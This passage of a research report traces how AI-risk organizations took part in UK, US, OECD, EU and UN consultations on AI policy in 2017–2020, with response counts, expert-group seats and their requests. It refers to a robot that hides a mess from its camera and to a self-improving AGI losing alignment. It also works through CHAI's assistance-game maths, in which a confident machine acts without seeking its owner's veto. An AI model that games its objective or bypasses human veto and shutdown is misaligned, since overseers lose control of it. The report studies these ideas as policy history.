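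Nine responses are easy to find because their senders announced or posted them. Five came from trade associations: the Chamber, the Business Roundtable, the software association BSA (2020), the technology association TechNet and the American Bankers Association. EPIC (2020) is the only one of the nine senders that clearly fits the definition of civil society. The Committee for Justice, a legal advocacy group, might be a second; Levey (2020) announced its filing in *Comments to the OMB Regarding the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) filed with researchers from the university's Berkman Klein Center, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, sent *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020).

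None of the nine is from the core roster or the wider ring. This is only weak evidence that those organizations did not comment, because trade associations and advocacy groups post their comments partly to show members and supporters that they are active, and a small research institute has less reason to do so. For the same reason, five-ninths is not a reliable estimate of industry's share of the responses. The nine show only that at least five trade associations and one civil-society group took part. The response rate therefore excludes the OMB consultation until someone has searched the whole docket.

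### Response rates across the dockets

The overall response rate for the three searchable lists was 37.5 per cent, but organizations differed widely. FHI responded to all three consultations, FLI to two, and CFI, CSER, CHAI and OpenAI to one each. MIRI and GCRI did not respond to any. On the looser count, CFI's researchers took part in all three, which raises the total to 11 out of 24, or 46 per cent. Removing OpenAI barely changes the original rate, since the other seven organizations responded 8 times out of 21, or 38 per cent. With the White Paper included, FHI and FLI sent or signed 7 of the 11 confirmed responses.

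The wider group of organizations had a slightly higher response rate. DeepMind and The Future Society responded to the House of Lords consultation, CLTC and CSET took part in both NIST rounds, and the Partnership on AI responded to the first. The group made 7 of a possible 14 responses, not counting CSET in 2017.

The industry comparison can use a fixed list of the five large companies that launched the Partnership on AI: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Three answered the Lords, four answered NIST's request and two commented on its draft plan. That is 9 out of 15 possible responses, or 60 per cent, if DeepMind's evidence to the Lords is not counted as a second response from Google. The comparison is demanding because these companies were among the richest in the world and employed staff to deal with governments. FHI had a better response record than Amazon, Facebook or Google.

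The five companies could also leave some of the responding to their trade associations. Six industry respondents appear in all three lists, compared with one AI-risk organization. The six are the trade associations BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, along with IBM, Microsoft, Accenture and the software company Workday. No civil-society group appears in more than one of the three lists, though EPIC answered both NIST and OMB.

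Industry's advantage therefore came mostly from having more organizations. A typical core organization was somewhat less likely to respond than a very large technology company, but there were only eight core organizations, compared with hundreds of companies with some interest in AI. Even if all eight had sent separate letters in NIST's first round, their letters would have made up only about 8 per cent of the docket, far below industry's share.

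The 37.5 per cent figure may not hold for all ten consultations. Two of the three lists come from the same agency in the same summer, and the same coalition responded both times, so those two are not independent tests. Nobody has counted the roster's responses to the research-plan, export-control, Australian and UNESCO consultations. NITRD's published list of 46 entries on the research plan would be the easiest to add, and one letter from the roster would be about 2 per cent of those entries.

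Across all ten, 11 responses are certain, including the two to the White Paper. Fifteen absences are also certain if no responses are missing where the Lords' numbering has gaps. The outcomes of the other 54 opportunities to respond are unknown. The overall response rate could therefore be anywhere from 14 per cent (11 ÷ 80) to 81 per cent (65 ÷ 80), which is too wide a range to be of much use.

The table gives the main count for the six consultations, with repeat senders merged where a list of names makes that possible. The percentages are shares of submissions.

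| Consultation | Total | Core AI-risk submissions | Industry | Civil society | Core organizations responding, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords, 2017 | 215 | 3 (1.4%) | 53 (25%) | 11 (5.1%) | 3 |
| Draft EU ethics guidelines, 2018–19 | Over 500 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| NIST request, 2019 | 91 | 3 (3.3%) | 49 (54%) | 3 (3.3%) | 4 |
| NIST draft plan, 2019 | 43 | 1 (2.3%) | 24 (56%) | 0 | 2 |
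| OMB draft memorandum, 2020 | Unknown | None confirmed | At least 5 | At least 1 | Unknown |
| EU White Paper, 2020 | 1,215 | At least 2 (0.16%) | 352 (29%) | 160 (13%) | At least 2 |
| EU White Paper without citizens | 809 | At least 2 (0.25%) | 352 (44%) | 160 (20%) | At least 2 |

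## Bodies that drafted through invited experts

Groups of invited experts wrote the first drafts of some of the period's main AI texts. Members could help choose the subjects, see early drafts and argue over the wording in meetings, and little of this would appear in a docket. A count of written comments therefore misses part of what AI-risk organizations, companies and civil-society groups did. The OECD's AI principles had no docket, and the EU's ethics guidelines opened for public comment only after the experts had written a draft. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also had an advisory role at the United Nations.

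### The OECD's AI principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body. In May 2018, its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group to scope principles for trust in AI, with a draft recommendation to follow in 2019 (OECD, 2024). The OECD's 36 member countries and six other countries adopted the principles on 22 May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) carried the announcement, which called them the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI.

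The expert group had 55 members, according to the OECD's list of participants. Governments and the European Commission held 33 of the seats. Four standing advisory bodies, through which outside groups take part in the OECD's work, held nine more: four for business, two for trade unions, two for civil society and one for the technical community. The other 13 members were invited experts.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was one of those 13 and the only member from the core roster. Two others came from the wider ring: Verity Harding of DeepMind and Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative, the Future Society project that had also given evidence to the Lords. Nobody from FHI, CSER, CFI, FLI, CHAI, MIRI or GCRI was a member or among the 17 other people the OECD thanked for contributing.

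The core roster therefore had 1.8 per cent of the seats, within the range of its shares in the three searchable dockets. Industry had seven seats (13 per cent), or eight with DeepMind. Civil society had five (9 per cent), counting the two trade unionists and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum. Industry's share was small compared with its share at NIST, but governments held most of the seats. Among the 22 members who represented neither a government nor the Commission, industry had almost a third of the seats.

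OpenAI, IBM, Microsoft and EPIC each had someone in the expert group and also responded to NIST's consultation in 2019. The group gave them another way to contribute to AI policy, besides public comments.

The OECD seems not to have issued an open call for comments. It described the process as participatory, with input from a broad range of sources, but its account focuses on the expert group, and no other account of the drafting mentions a public consultation. Without an open invitation, there is no response rate to calculate for the OECD. FHI's absence from the group is not evidence that it lacked interest, since the OECD may never have asked it to join.

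Members worked on questions that officials have usually settled before commenters see them. One subgroup discussed what counts as AI, and another discussed the stages of an AI system's life cycle. The group's report set out a common understanding of an AI system, and the OECD used this work in the draft recommendation. Such a definition affects which systems the principles cover.

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in the expert group, explained in *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) that the OECD reviewed the group's proposals and developed them into the principles. The committee responsible consists of delegates from member countries and partners, so governments, which held most of the seats in the expert group, also controlled the next stage.

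The committee then made the arrangement more permanent. In July 2019 it agreed to create an informal network of AI experts, which first met in early 2020, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024).

### The European Commission's expert group

On 9 March 2018, the European Commission invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which would write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. Applicants had a month to apply as individuals, as organizations, or as representatives of an interest shared by several organizations. The *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for up to 30 members, but the Commission appointed 52 that June from nearly 500 applications, according to its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The announcement does not name the unsuccessful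 applicants, who may have included AI-risk organizations, so the rate at which these organizations applied cannot be calculated, just as a response rate cannot be calculated for the OECD.

Published figures for the membership differ, partly because people left and the Commission replaced them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, wrote in his slides *AI at the service of society* (2019) that the group originally had 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who answered a parliamentary question about the group, put the final membership at 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities. Breton (2022) grouped the last two as ten, which suggests that Metzinger's ten for civil society also included public bodies. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022)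 counted 56 members, including 26 representing business and six from civil society. The higher total may include both people who left and their replacements.

Business therefore had 44 to 46 per cent of the seats, depending on the count, which is close to its 44 per cent share of organizations' submissions on the White Paper in 2020. Civil society had about 12 per cent of the expert group's final seats, compared with 20 per cent of those submissions.

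The group's membership was disputed. Thiébault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that six people from civil society was "very, very low". His own organization got in only when one of its member unions gave up a place. EUobserver also reported, from internal documents, that the Commission had first planned for more civil-society experts and fewer from companies. Breton defended the membership by saying that the group had to advise on investment as well as ethics, and needed companies of different types, sizes and sectors.

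Jaan Tallinn, who helped found both CSER and FLI, was one of the 52 experts. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* introduced him as a founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa and an early investor in DeepMind, and listed him alongside a Google researcher. He seems to have been the only member with a leading role in any of the eight organizations. Whether his seat counts toward the core roster depends on the rule used. Under the rule for written comments, an organization gets credit only when someone acts in its name, so the roster had no seats. If his ties to CSER and FLI are enough, it had one, or 1.9 per cent.

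Members of the AI HLG had much more influence over its texts than people who only submitted comments. Under the European Commission's *Rules of procedure of the AI HLG*, one of two working groups prepared each text, and the whole group could comment on it before adopting it. Members commented on working documents, could act as rapporteurs, and decided by consensus or, if there was a vote, by simple majority. Those who voted against a text or abstained could attach a summary of their reasons. Official observers could join the discussion if the chair allowed it, but they could not help formulate the advice.

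Members of the expert group also decided what to do with the public's comments on the draft guidelines, a task the European Commission left to them. The public could comment until 1 February 2019. Metzinger's slides show three later meetings, on 14 February, 25 February and 18–19 March, at which members were to discuss the feedback, seek consensus chapter by chapter and finish the text.

But membership took a lot of time. The call provided for four to seven meetings a year, each requiring preparation, and the Commission paid only travel and subsistence. A company with a policy department could spare the time more easily than an institute with a handful of researchers. Members also had a duty of professional secrecy. The Commission promised to publish minutes and members' submissions, with some exceptions, but much of what outsiders know about the group's arguments comes from members who spoke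 about them later.

FLI also had some influence on the draft through its Asilomar AI Principles, published more than a year earlier, in 2017. The experts took their five ethical principles from AI4People, a project that had compared six earlier sets of principles, including FLI's. Luciano Floridi, the first author of the AI4People paper, was a member of the expert group. This influence would not show up in a count of comments or seats.

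### The dispute over long-term risks

The draft that the European Commission released in December 2018 had a short passage on "potential longer-term concerns". Its examples were AI with subjective experience, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. Unlike the systems of the time, an AGI would not be limited to particular domains. The experts thought such developments might be very unlikely but could do great harm, and they wanted resources spent on reducing the uncertainty.

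The experts wrote in a footnote that a self-improving AGI "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing guaranteed that its goals would stay the same as it rewrote itself. This worry is narrower than the example of the robot that hides the mess, whose designer chose a faulty goal at the start. Officials of the period seldom mentioned the problem, so its appearance in an official draft is striking.

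The passage came with a notice that it had been "highly controversial" among members, who had not agreed on how far these areas raised concerns. The members asked the public for specific comments. The wider chapter, which also covered covert AI systems, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, had a similar notice, so their disagreement was not limited to long-term risk.

In slides from March 2019, shortly before the guidelines came out, Metzinger called them "short-sighted" and dominated by industry, and listed both AGI and artificial consciousness as unsolved issues. After publication he wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed" (quoted in Häggström 2019). Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was not a member of the group, but he worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines towards the end of the process. This gave him closer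 access to the drafting than ordinary commenters had, but none of the text reached the final version.

In the same article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints in part, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. He also objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

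The group's best-known quarrel was over red lines, meaning uses of AI that the EU would prohibit outright. Metzinger, who was assigned to lead the work on them, told EUobserver that the chair, former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed. The red lines then dropped off the agenda. Other members also recalled friction with companies. According to EUobserver, Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the text, and the group refused.

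These two disputes provide little evidence that companies removed the long-term risks from the text. The ultimatum, as Metzinger told it, was about prohibitions, and the draft does not identify who opposed the longer-term passage. In *Applied ethics* (2025), Metzinger recalled that "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" had dismissed artificial consciousness, which puts some of the blame on people outside industry. He is the main witness in both cases, and he was on the losing side. Much of his long-term concern was about machines that might suffer, a different problem from goal alignment. Neither he nor EUobserver described what Tallinn argued, so their accounts do not show whether including a co-founder of two AI-risk organizations made any difference.

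### The UN's digital cooperation roadmap

In July 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a panel on digital cooperation, chaired by Melinda Gates and Alibaba founder Jack Ma. The panel reported in June 2019, and Guterres published a plan for acting on its recommendations on 11 June 2020, according to IISD's *Digital cooperation must connect, respect, protect*.

FLI was a "champion" for the AI part of this plan, along with the governments of France and Finland, the UN's data initiative Global Pulse, UNESCO and the office of a UN special adviser. This list comes from FLI's *Enhancing multilateral engagement in the governance of AI*, which also states that FLI was invited to take the role. If the list is complete, FLI was the only AI-risk organization among the six champions, and none of the others was a company, rights group or consumer group. FLI apparently filled the civil society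 role itself, since it later called itself "the civil society champion for AI" in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023).

As a champion, FLI could help write a recommendation alongside governments and UN bodies before the Secretary-General published his plan. The champions proposed an advisory body on global AI cooperation, with members from different sectors, and the UN's summary of the plan, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists such a body among its next steps. This is a closer match between proposal and outcome than any in the record of the OECD or EU groups, but FLI was one of several champions and may not have originated the idea.

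According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the proposed new body would build countries' capacity to develop and use AI, bring underrepresented countries and groups into the discussion, and apply AI to the UN's development goals. The proposal was not about goal alignment, but FLI could still use its role as a champion elsewhere. In its 2020 comments on the White Paper, FLI mentioned its work as a champion in the first paragraph, before asking the European Commission for anything.

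## What they asked the UK Parliament and US agencies for

None of the AI-risk organizations that wrote to NIST in June 2019 used the word "alignment" for the goals of an AI system. In a joint letter, the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) and its partners wrote of "alignment" with international standards bodies. OpenAI (2019) hoped NIST would help industry and academia "to align" on common approaches. The Center for Human Compatible AI (CHAI) discussed faulty objectives at more length than either but did not use the word, so a keyword search would have missed the most relevant submission and returned the other two as false hits.

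### Sorting the requests

It is more reliable to read each request and put it in one of four classes:

- The request names goal alignment, by that term or a close equivalent such as "value alignment".
- The request describes goal alignment in other words, for example by asking developers to consider what their objective leaves out.
- The request is for safety or robustness in general.
- The request is for something else, such as privacy, explanations of decisions or a change in how officials buy software.

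The example of the cleaning robot that throws a rug over the mess helps classify doubtful requests. If the robot's maker could fully meet a request and keep selling the same robot, the request is not for goal alignment. A rule that the robot must withstand hacking would count as general safety. A rule that the maker must test whether the robot cleans the room or only hides the mess from its camera would count as goal alignment, even if the rule didn't use that term.

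An organization may also explain the problem at length and then request something else. Distinguishing the explanation from the request is useful because an explanation can change how officials think, while a request gives them something to put in the policy text.

Nearly all the material in this section comes from the Lords inquiry and NIST's two consultation rounds. No organization on the core roster is confirmed to have commented on the US budget office's 2020 draft memorandum, so this section includes no requests from that consultation.

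### The House of Lords, 2017

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence told respondents that it preferred short submissions, and its page limit left little room to explain an unfamiliar risk. Simon Beard and his CSER colleagues began their evidence with a more familiar subject, who gains from AI. In *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Beard (2017) argued that the committee should care about how AI's benefits are distributed as well as how large they are. This responded to the committee's question about who was gaining the most and the least.

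The second part of the evidence dealt with the catastrophic risk that future advances in AI might pose, which Beard put under the committee's question on ethical implications. In the third part, he discussed how governments might reduce the risks and warned that their intervention could also make the problem worse. Catastrophic risk belongs with general safety in this classification because a catastrophe could also come from people misusing a system that does exactly what they want.

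According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), CFI sent its own evidence, written mainly by its executive director, Stephen Cave. Each centre had helped with the other's paper, so any request they shared would not count as independent support. CSER's announcement summarizes Beard's evidence but not Cave's, so Cave's remains unclassified.

FHI seems to have been the most direct of the three. The Entrepreneurs Network (2018), a British think tank, described the institute's written evidence as explicit about long-term AI safety and mentioned an offer to help with policy on the subject. It also noted that Nick Bostrom did not go into these risks when he appeared before the committee. "Long-term AI safety" could mean goal alignment, which FHI had described in detail to the White House a year earlier, or something broader. Because the description is second-hand, it is safer to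 class the evidence as general safety.

Privacy International, a London rights group, answered many of the same questions but had very different worries. *Submission of evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee* (Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben, 2017) raised concerns about systems that identify and track people, predict their behaviour, feed into decisions about them, or collect and share their data. Its examples were already in use or close to it. One machine-learning system had identified about 69 per cent of protesters who covered their faces with caps and scarves. A separate study had picked out 75 per cent of the mobile phone users in a dataset from just two of their apps.

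Privacy International and the CSER researchers agreed that the distribution of AI's benefits mattered. Privacy International's Kaltheuner and Polatin-Reuben wrote that large technology companies gained most, while risky uses often affected people who were already vulnerable, such as low-wage job applicants sorted by opaque hiring software. Privacy International thought that the public saw AI as not quite here yet, which could lead regulation to focus on speculative technologies, whereas Beard wanted the committee to look at future advances.

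Even so, one of Privacy International's concerns could have appeared in an AI-risk submission. Of all opaque systems, it worried most about highly complex ones that could cause harm their designers cannot predict and the public cannot easily discover. It proposed banning opaque systems from making or informing consequential decisions. The ban would make a faulty objective easier to notice but would not correct it.

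### The joint letter to NIST

NIST asked mostly about technical standards, which are agreed specifications, tests or procedures that companies usually adopt by choice. The central argument of the joint letter, dated 6 June 2019, was that the market gives firms little reason to help write safety standards for research. Firms develop and follow standards when customers demand them, when they improve a firm's reputation, or when they offer some protection in court. These incentives are strongest for standards that affect sales, and experiments still in the laboratory have no buyers.

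It follows that officials who measure the need for standards by what companies request will underestimate the need for safety standards. The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners added that increasingly capable systems could pose serious risks, and that the need would go unmet without more government involvement. They suggested five standards:

- Certificates of adversarially robust training would show that a developer had trained and tested a system to cope with inputs unlike its training data, including inputs that an attacker had designed to fool it.
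- Standard levels of explainability would grade a system by who can understand it, how complete and how easy to obtain the explanation is, and whether it reports what the algorithm did or makes up a plausible reason afterwards.
- A shared vocabulary would let systems explain their behaviour in the terms of a particular field, such as finance or medicine.
- A safety process standard would apply during research and development, before a product reaches the market.
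- Machine-readable declarations would let developers, or the systems themselves, attest to certain facts in a standard format. A mapping service, for example, would declare whether sponsorship had influenced the route it recommended.

As part of the proposed declarations, developers would state which side effects they expected from a system and how they had designed it to reduce them. This was the request closest to goal alignment. The group meant side effects relative to the system's intended goals, and cited DeepMind researchers' work on measuring them. For example, a cleaning robot causes a side effect if it knocks over a vase because doing so doesn't affect its reward. The idea is close to Stuart Russell's warning about the variables that an objective leaves out, and the declaration would give buyers a document they could check.

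The declaration would cover only the side effects that a developer had thought of, and objectives often leave things out because nobody thought of them. It would still force developers to consider side effects, and an injured customer could point to it if the developer had completed it carelessly.

The safety process standard was broader. One version was a checklist on which researchers would record, before implementing a system, its precise specification, the steps they had taken to make it robust, and their methods of assurance. Another would sort projects by risk and set precautions for each level. The standard is mainly a request for general safety, because a precise specification, such as "no mess visible to the camera", can still be the wrong one.

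Because of an editing slip, the summary at the start of the section lists the shared vocabulary for explanations twice and leaves out the safety process standard. An official who read only the summary would not have known that the group had proposed one.

The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners also wanted the government to set up a National Testbed for AI within NIST, to help get standards written and used. The testbed would bring together expertise from NIST's robotics, privacy and cybersecurity programmes and give outside researchers access to data and computing power. Testbeds matter to standards because a standard for robustness, for example, is of little use until someone has worked out how to measure robustness.

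They wanted NIST's plan to signal that standards would become requirements in future government contracts. Companies that hoped to sell to the government would then have a reason to help write the standards and meet them. The group thought that if the requirements covered safety during research as well as in the finished product, government purchases could partly make up for weak market demand. This approach would put little pressure on laboratories with no interest in federal contracts.

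The group also advised on unintended effects of the standards. Compliance might become an informal defence against lawsuits, owners of essential patents might profit, and small firms might struggle with the cost. The group proposed plain-language guidance on the legal effects and technical help or subsidies for small firms, but insisted that the burden on them should never lead to weaker standards than the public needed.

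The letter talked about market failure, but it was cautious. The group called current federal policy on standards adequate, endorsed the policy's preference for setting performance targets over prescribing designs, and argued that international standards would help American firms sell abroad. The letter started from the OECD principles, which the United States had just adopted, and the assessment list in the EU expert group's guidelines. It mentioned possible dangers in "the long-term development of the technology" in a sentence about trust and international standards. An official could have accepted most of the requests without holding any view on catastrophic risk, and the group probably intended this.

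### Ten changes to NIST's draft plan

In July the same group (GovAI, FLI and CLTC) reviewed NIST's draft line by line. The table sorts their proposed changes.

| Proposed change | Class |
|---|---|
| Add an appendix showing which standards and standards bodies belong in each category of NIST's tables | Something else |
| Delete a sentence that left system owners to decide which risks to accept | Something else |
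| State that work on ethical, governance and privacy standards is already under way | Something else |
| Call ethical considerations especially important where AI affects people more directly, instead of tying them to the degree of risk | Something else |
| Add that standards should help systems function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles | General safety |
| Add fairness and accountability to the characteristics of trustworthy AI | Something else |
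| Add security to the purposes of testing | General safety |
| Extend auditing tools to the broader consequences of using a system | Something else |
| Refer to "safe and trustworthy" products in federal procurement | General safety |
| Ask for a "principled, but flexible" approach to standards in regulation and procurement | Something else |

None of the ten changes names or describes goal alignment. The closest is the one on auditing, since a system's broader consequences could include side effects of a faulty objective. But the group's stated reason for that change was that a system might have disproportionate or unintended effects on particular communities, a concern rights groups shared.

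The proposed deletion was closest to the June letter. NIST had written that system owners ultimately decide which risks to accept, mitigate or avoid. The group objected that other people may bear those risks too, and noted that makers of autonomous vehicles already have to follow regulations and standards when making such decisions. Leaving the choice to owners would have built into the plan the same market failure the group had described a month earlier.

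The group appealed to the OECD principles to support the sentence on safe life cycles and the word "principled". Agencies find it harder to refuse wording that their own government has already accepted. But this tactic can only secure what earlier texts contain, and the passages the group relied on were about robustness, security and safety.

The ten changes do not include the declaration of side effects or the safety process standard. This may be because NIST's comment form suits small edits better than new proposals, though the group did ask for an entire appendix.

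### CHAI's objection to fixed objectives

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) told NIST that almost the whole field of AI rested on a mistaken "standard model", in which a designer specifies an objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. Game-playing programs maximize their chance of winning, and systems that learn by trial and error maximize a reward. Control theory, statistics and operations research use the same model. NIST had asked which AI standards already existed, and CHAI answered that this model was one, because nearly all of the field's competitions and benchmarks rely on it.

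CHAI argued that it is a mistake to assume people can state their objectives fully and correctly. In real situations they cannot, and they may not know what they prefer until they have some experience of the alternatives. A machine that optimizes the wrong objective can do any amount of harm. CHAI gave the example of social media systems, already in wide use, that select content to maximize clicks. CHAI expected the harm to grow as machines became more capable.

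CHAI's alternative was the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine's task is to help a person. The machine's payoff is the same as the person's, but the machine starts without full information about what that payoff is. According to CHAI, such a machine will provably defer to the person and let the person switch it off. The standard model is an extreme case in which the machine has full information about the person's payoff from the start.

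### Why an uncertain machine defers

A small example shows how uncertainty leads to deference. Suppose a machine is considering an action that would be worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2

The machine could instead propose the action and give the owner a chance to veto it. An owner who always judges correctly will allow a good action and block a bad one, so the loss of 10 becomes 0:

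0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

The machine gains 4 by asking. It does not need a separate rule requiring it to obey, because its payoff is the owner's payoff and the owner has information it lacks. The same reasoning applies to an off switch, which is a veto over whatever the machine would do next.

Real owners make mistakes, however. Suppose the owner judges wrongly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *q*, and a bad one with probability *q*:

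0.6 × 10 × (1 − *q*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *q* = 6 − 10*q*

Deferring is better than acting at once only when 6 − 10*q* is greater than 2, or *q* is below 0.4. If the owner is wrong one time in ten, deferring is worth 5. If the owner is wrong half the time, deferring is worth only 1, and the machine does better to act without asking.

The threshold of 0.4 equals the machine's chance of doing harm if it acts alone. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the machine should defer only to someone who errs less often than that. The machine will therefore defer less as it grows more confident. If it puts the probability that the action is good at 0.95, acting is worth 9 and deferring to the owner who errs one time in ten is worth 8.5, so it acts.

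Going ahead is the right decision if 0.95 is the true probability. But a machine that is confident and mistaken will also go ahead, for the same reason, and a machine that is completely certain has nothing to gain from asking anyone. Deference in an assistance game therefore depends on the machine having the right amount of doubt and on people judging reasonably well. CHAI acknowledged part of this difficulty when it told NIST that its research was trying to allow for human imperfection more generally, and for several people and several machines at once.

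### What CHAI asked for

CHAI asked NIST for steps that companies, universities and funders could take with the systems they already had. It presented assistance games as research that it hoped would become the dominant way to design AI, but did not ask NIST to make them a standard.

The request closest to the theory was for a new kind of audit. An outside auditor would work out what a system can affect, define which of those effects (including changes to people's minds) count as benefits or harms, and then predict and measure whether the system does good. The Center for Human Compatible AI suggested asking, for example, whether a video game causes addictive behaviour and whether a content-selection system manipulates its users' opinions. This describes goal alignment in different words. The robot that hides the mess would fail such an audit even if its software had no bugs.

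CHAI also wanted anyone deploying an AI system in the United States to have to publish an account of its potential side effects on individuals and society. It reasoned that a company understands its own technology earlier and better than outsiders do, yet people expect it only to advertise the benefits. Drug companies already have to establish safety as well as efficacy, and builders file reports on environmental impact. If a product turned out to be addictive, the company might also have to warn its users. CHAI drafted a sample warning for social media apps that included an invented helpline, 1-800-APP-STOP.

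CHAI proposed a similar expectation for researchers. The US National Science Foundation required proposals to include a statement of "broader impacts", but this covered only benefits to society. CHAI wanted funders to reward applicants for discussing risks frankly and to penalize those who concealed them. It compared AI with research that makes dangerous pathogens more virulent and with cheap methods of enriching uranium, and told NIST to expect AI systems to pose comparable risks eventually, if they did not already. This is the most direct statement about catastrophic risk in the core roster's June submissions.

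Both proposals would reveal faulty objectives, but they also cover other risks. A company could therefore write only about the risk of criminals misusing its product and never mention what the product was optimizing.

Self-reporting also depends on candour, unlike the user studies CHAI proposed. Any software with enough American users would need an outside auditor to run a controlled study of its effects. CHAI sketched studies lasting from one month to ten years. The auditors would look at addiction, regret, memory, attention, literacy, and how well users got on with other people. Some measurements would only show correlations, for example between choosing to use an app and having trouble concentrating. Others could reveal causes, because the company can randomize some things, such as who sees its advertisements. Such a study could detect the harm from a system that maximizes clicks even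 if people disagreed about what the system's objective should have been.

A ten-year study would be slow to help, since most software changes many times in that period. NIST also could not have imposed these duties by itself, because it publishes voluntary standards and guidance and does not regulate companies. CHAI wrote of what companies "should be required" to do, though in places it said only that NIST should establish an expectation. The Center for the Governance of AI and its partners had been more careful, noting that some of their suggestions might need an act of Congress.

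CHAI's third proposed standard was that researchers who develop something others could easily misuse should take it to a committee before publishing it, much as universities review experiments on human subjects. OpenAI had recently declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about deceptive, biased or abusive text. CHAI called this a valuable precedent whether or not the model was dangerous. It also suggested that a national board, like the one that advises the US government on biosecurity, might eventually oversee AI development. These proposals address people's misuse of AI systems rather than the systems' goals.

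CHAI also made several shorter suggestions that went beyond what most commenters raised. It wanted people other than the builders to assess important systems. It mentioned international standards for tracking the manufacture and distribution of AI hardware, to make it harder for hostile groups to assemble large amounts of computing power. It also advised the federal government to endorse "AI safety", "AI transparency" and "AI accountability", reasoning that researchers move towards topics where they expect money and recognition. This list did not include goal alignment, even though CHAI had opened its comments by arguing for it.

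### OpenAI's testbed

In its narrower and more practical submission of 10 June, OpenAI asked NIST to host workshops and build an AI Safety Testbed, modelled on the agency's existing testbed for manufacturing robots. The testbed would have a computing cluster for assessing systems, a small robotics laboratory, and a suite of software tests open to everyone, including companies.

The tests would include environments for safe exploration, which OpenAI was then developing. Many AI systems learn by trial and error, and some of their errors may do damage. In OpenAI's environments, an agent has to learn its task in a simulated world full of hazards without causing harm along the way. A factory owner could one day require a robot's software to pass a standard set of these tests before the robot comes near any workers. Because the tests penalize harm that the task itself does not mention, this proposal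 describes a part of goal alignment. Its limit is similar to that of the declaration of side effects, since an agent can only show that it avoids the hazards someone has put into the test.

Two of the three June submissions from the core roster asked NIST for a testbed, and they may not have done so independently. GovAI's group and OpenAI each wrote that more research funding would allow "more timely delivery" of standards, which suggests that they had talked or had seen each other's drafts. CHAI recommended six of GovAI's publications to NIST. The agreement among these organizations is therefore weaker evidence of independent support than agreement among three separate letters would usually be.

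OpenAI addressed goal alignment only in its definition of safety, which went further than its requests. The definition included systems that check with people before critical decisions, and assurances that increasingly powerful systems will act on the human values "imparted to them by their developers or operators". OpenAI also referred NIST to a list of cases in which systems had met their stated objectives in ways their designers did not want.

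The phrase about developers and operators also implies, without discussion, that theirs are the values that count. A content system that maximizes clicks because its operator wants clicks would meet OpenAI's description, but such a system was CHAI's leading example of the problem. Goal alignment as CHAI understood it would also have to take account of the users.

OpenAI argued for acting early because it suspected that many safety techniques would have to be applied during development, even though some standards can apply to a finished product. For example, developers might train a system in agreed test environments or give it additional objectives that encourage safe behaviour. OpenAI expected several developers to build large systems within a few years and deploy them around the world. Governments could work on international standards in the meantime.

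OpenAI's most unusual request was for NIST to set standards for forecasts, because officials rely on predictions about AI and have no good way to decide between experts who disagree. A well-formed prediction would describe an unambiguous event, give a probability and set a date. OpenAI's example was a forecast that gave a 5 per cent chance that Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria before 1 January 2020.

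Forecasters would then build up a track record with a measure such as the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Assad was still president on that date, so the forecast scores 0.05², or 0.0025, where 0 is perfect. A pundit who had given a 60 per cent chance would score 0.36. Over many questions, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so the measure discourages exaggeration. It is less helpful for the predictions that matter most to AI-risk organizations, because forecasters cannot build up much of a track record on rare or distant catastrophes.

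### How industry and a think tank answered NIST

The Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives, warned NIST against "premature standards setting" for uses of AI that were still in their infancy. CHAI had instead complained that standards would always come after the damage was done as long as companies did not have to disclose the possible harms of their products.

They also disagreed about who should lead and how widely a standard should apply. The Business Roundtable wanted NIST to build on the private sector's work and to recognize that trustworthiness looks different in different industries. The AI-risk organizations said that some problems are common to all sectors. GovAI's group wanted the government to prioritize cross-sector standards for safety, transparency, security and accuracy, and CHAI preferred broad principles to "industry-specific micro-management".

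The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued that policymakers were in such a hurry to oversee AI that they were neglecting the technical standards good oversight depends on. For example, a law might require an algorithm to be transparent, but without an agreed definition and measure of transparency, nobody could tell whether a system complied. The Center for Data Innovation (2019) predicted that rules written without such standards would be arbitrary and ineffective.

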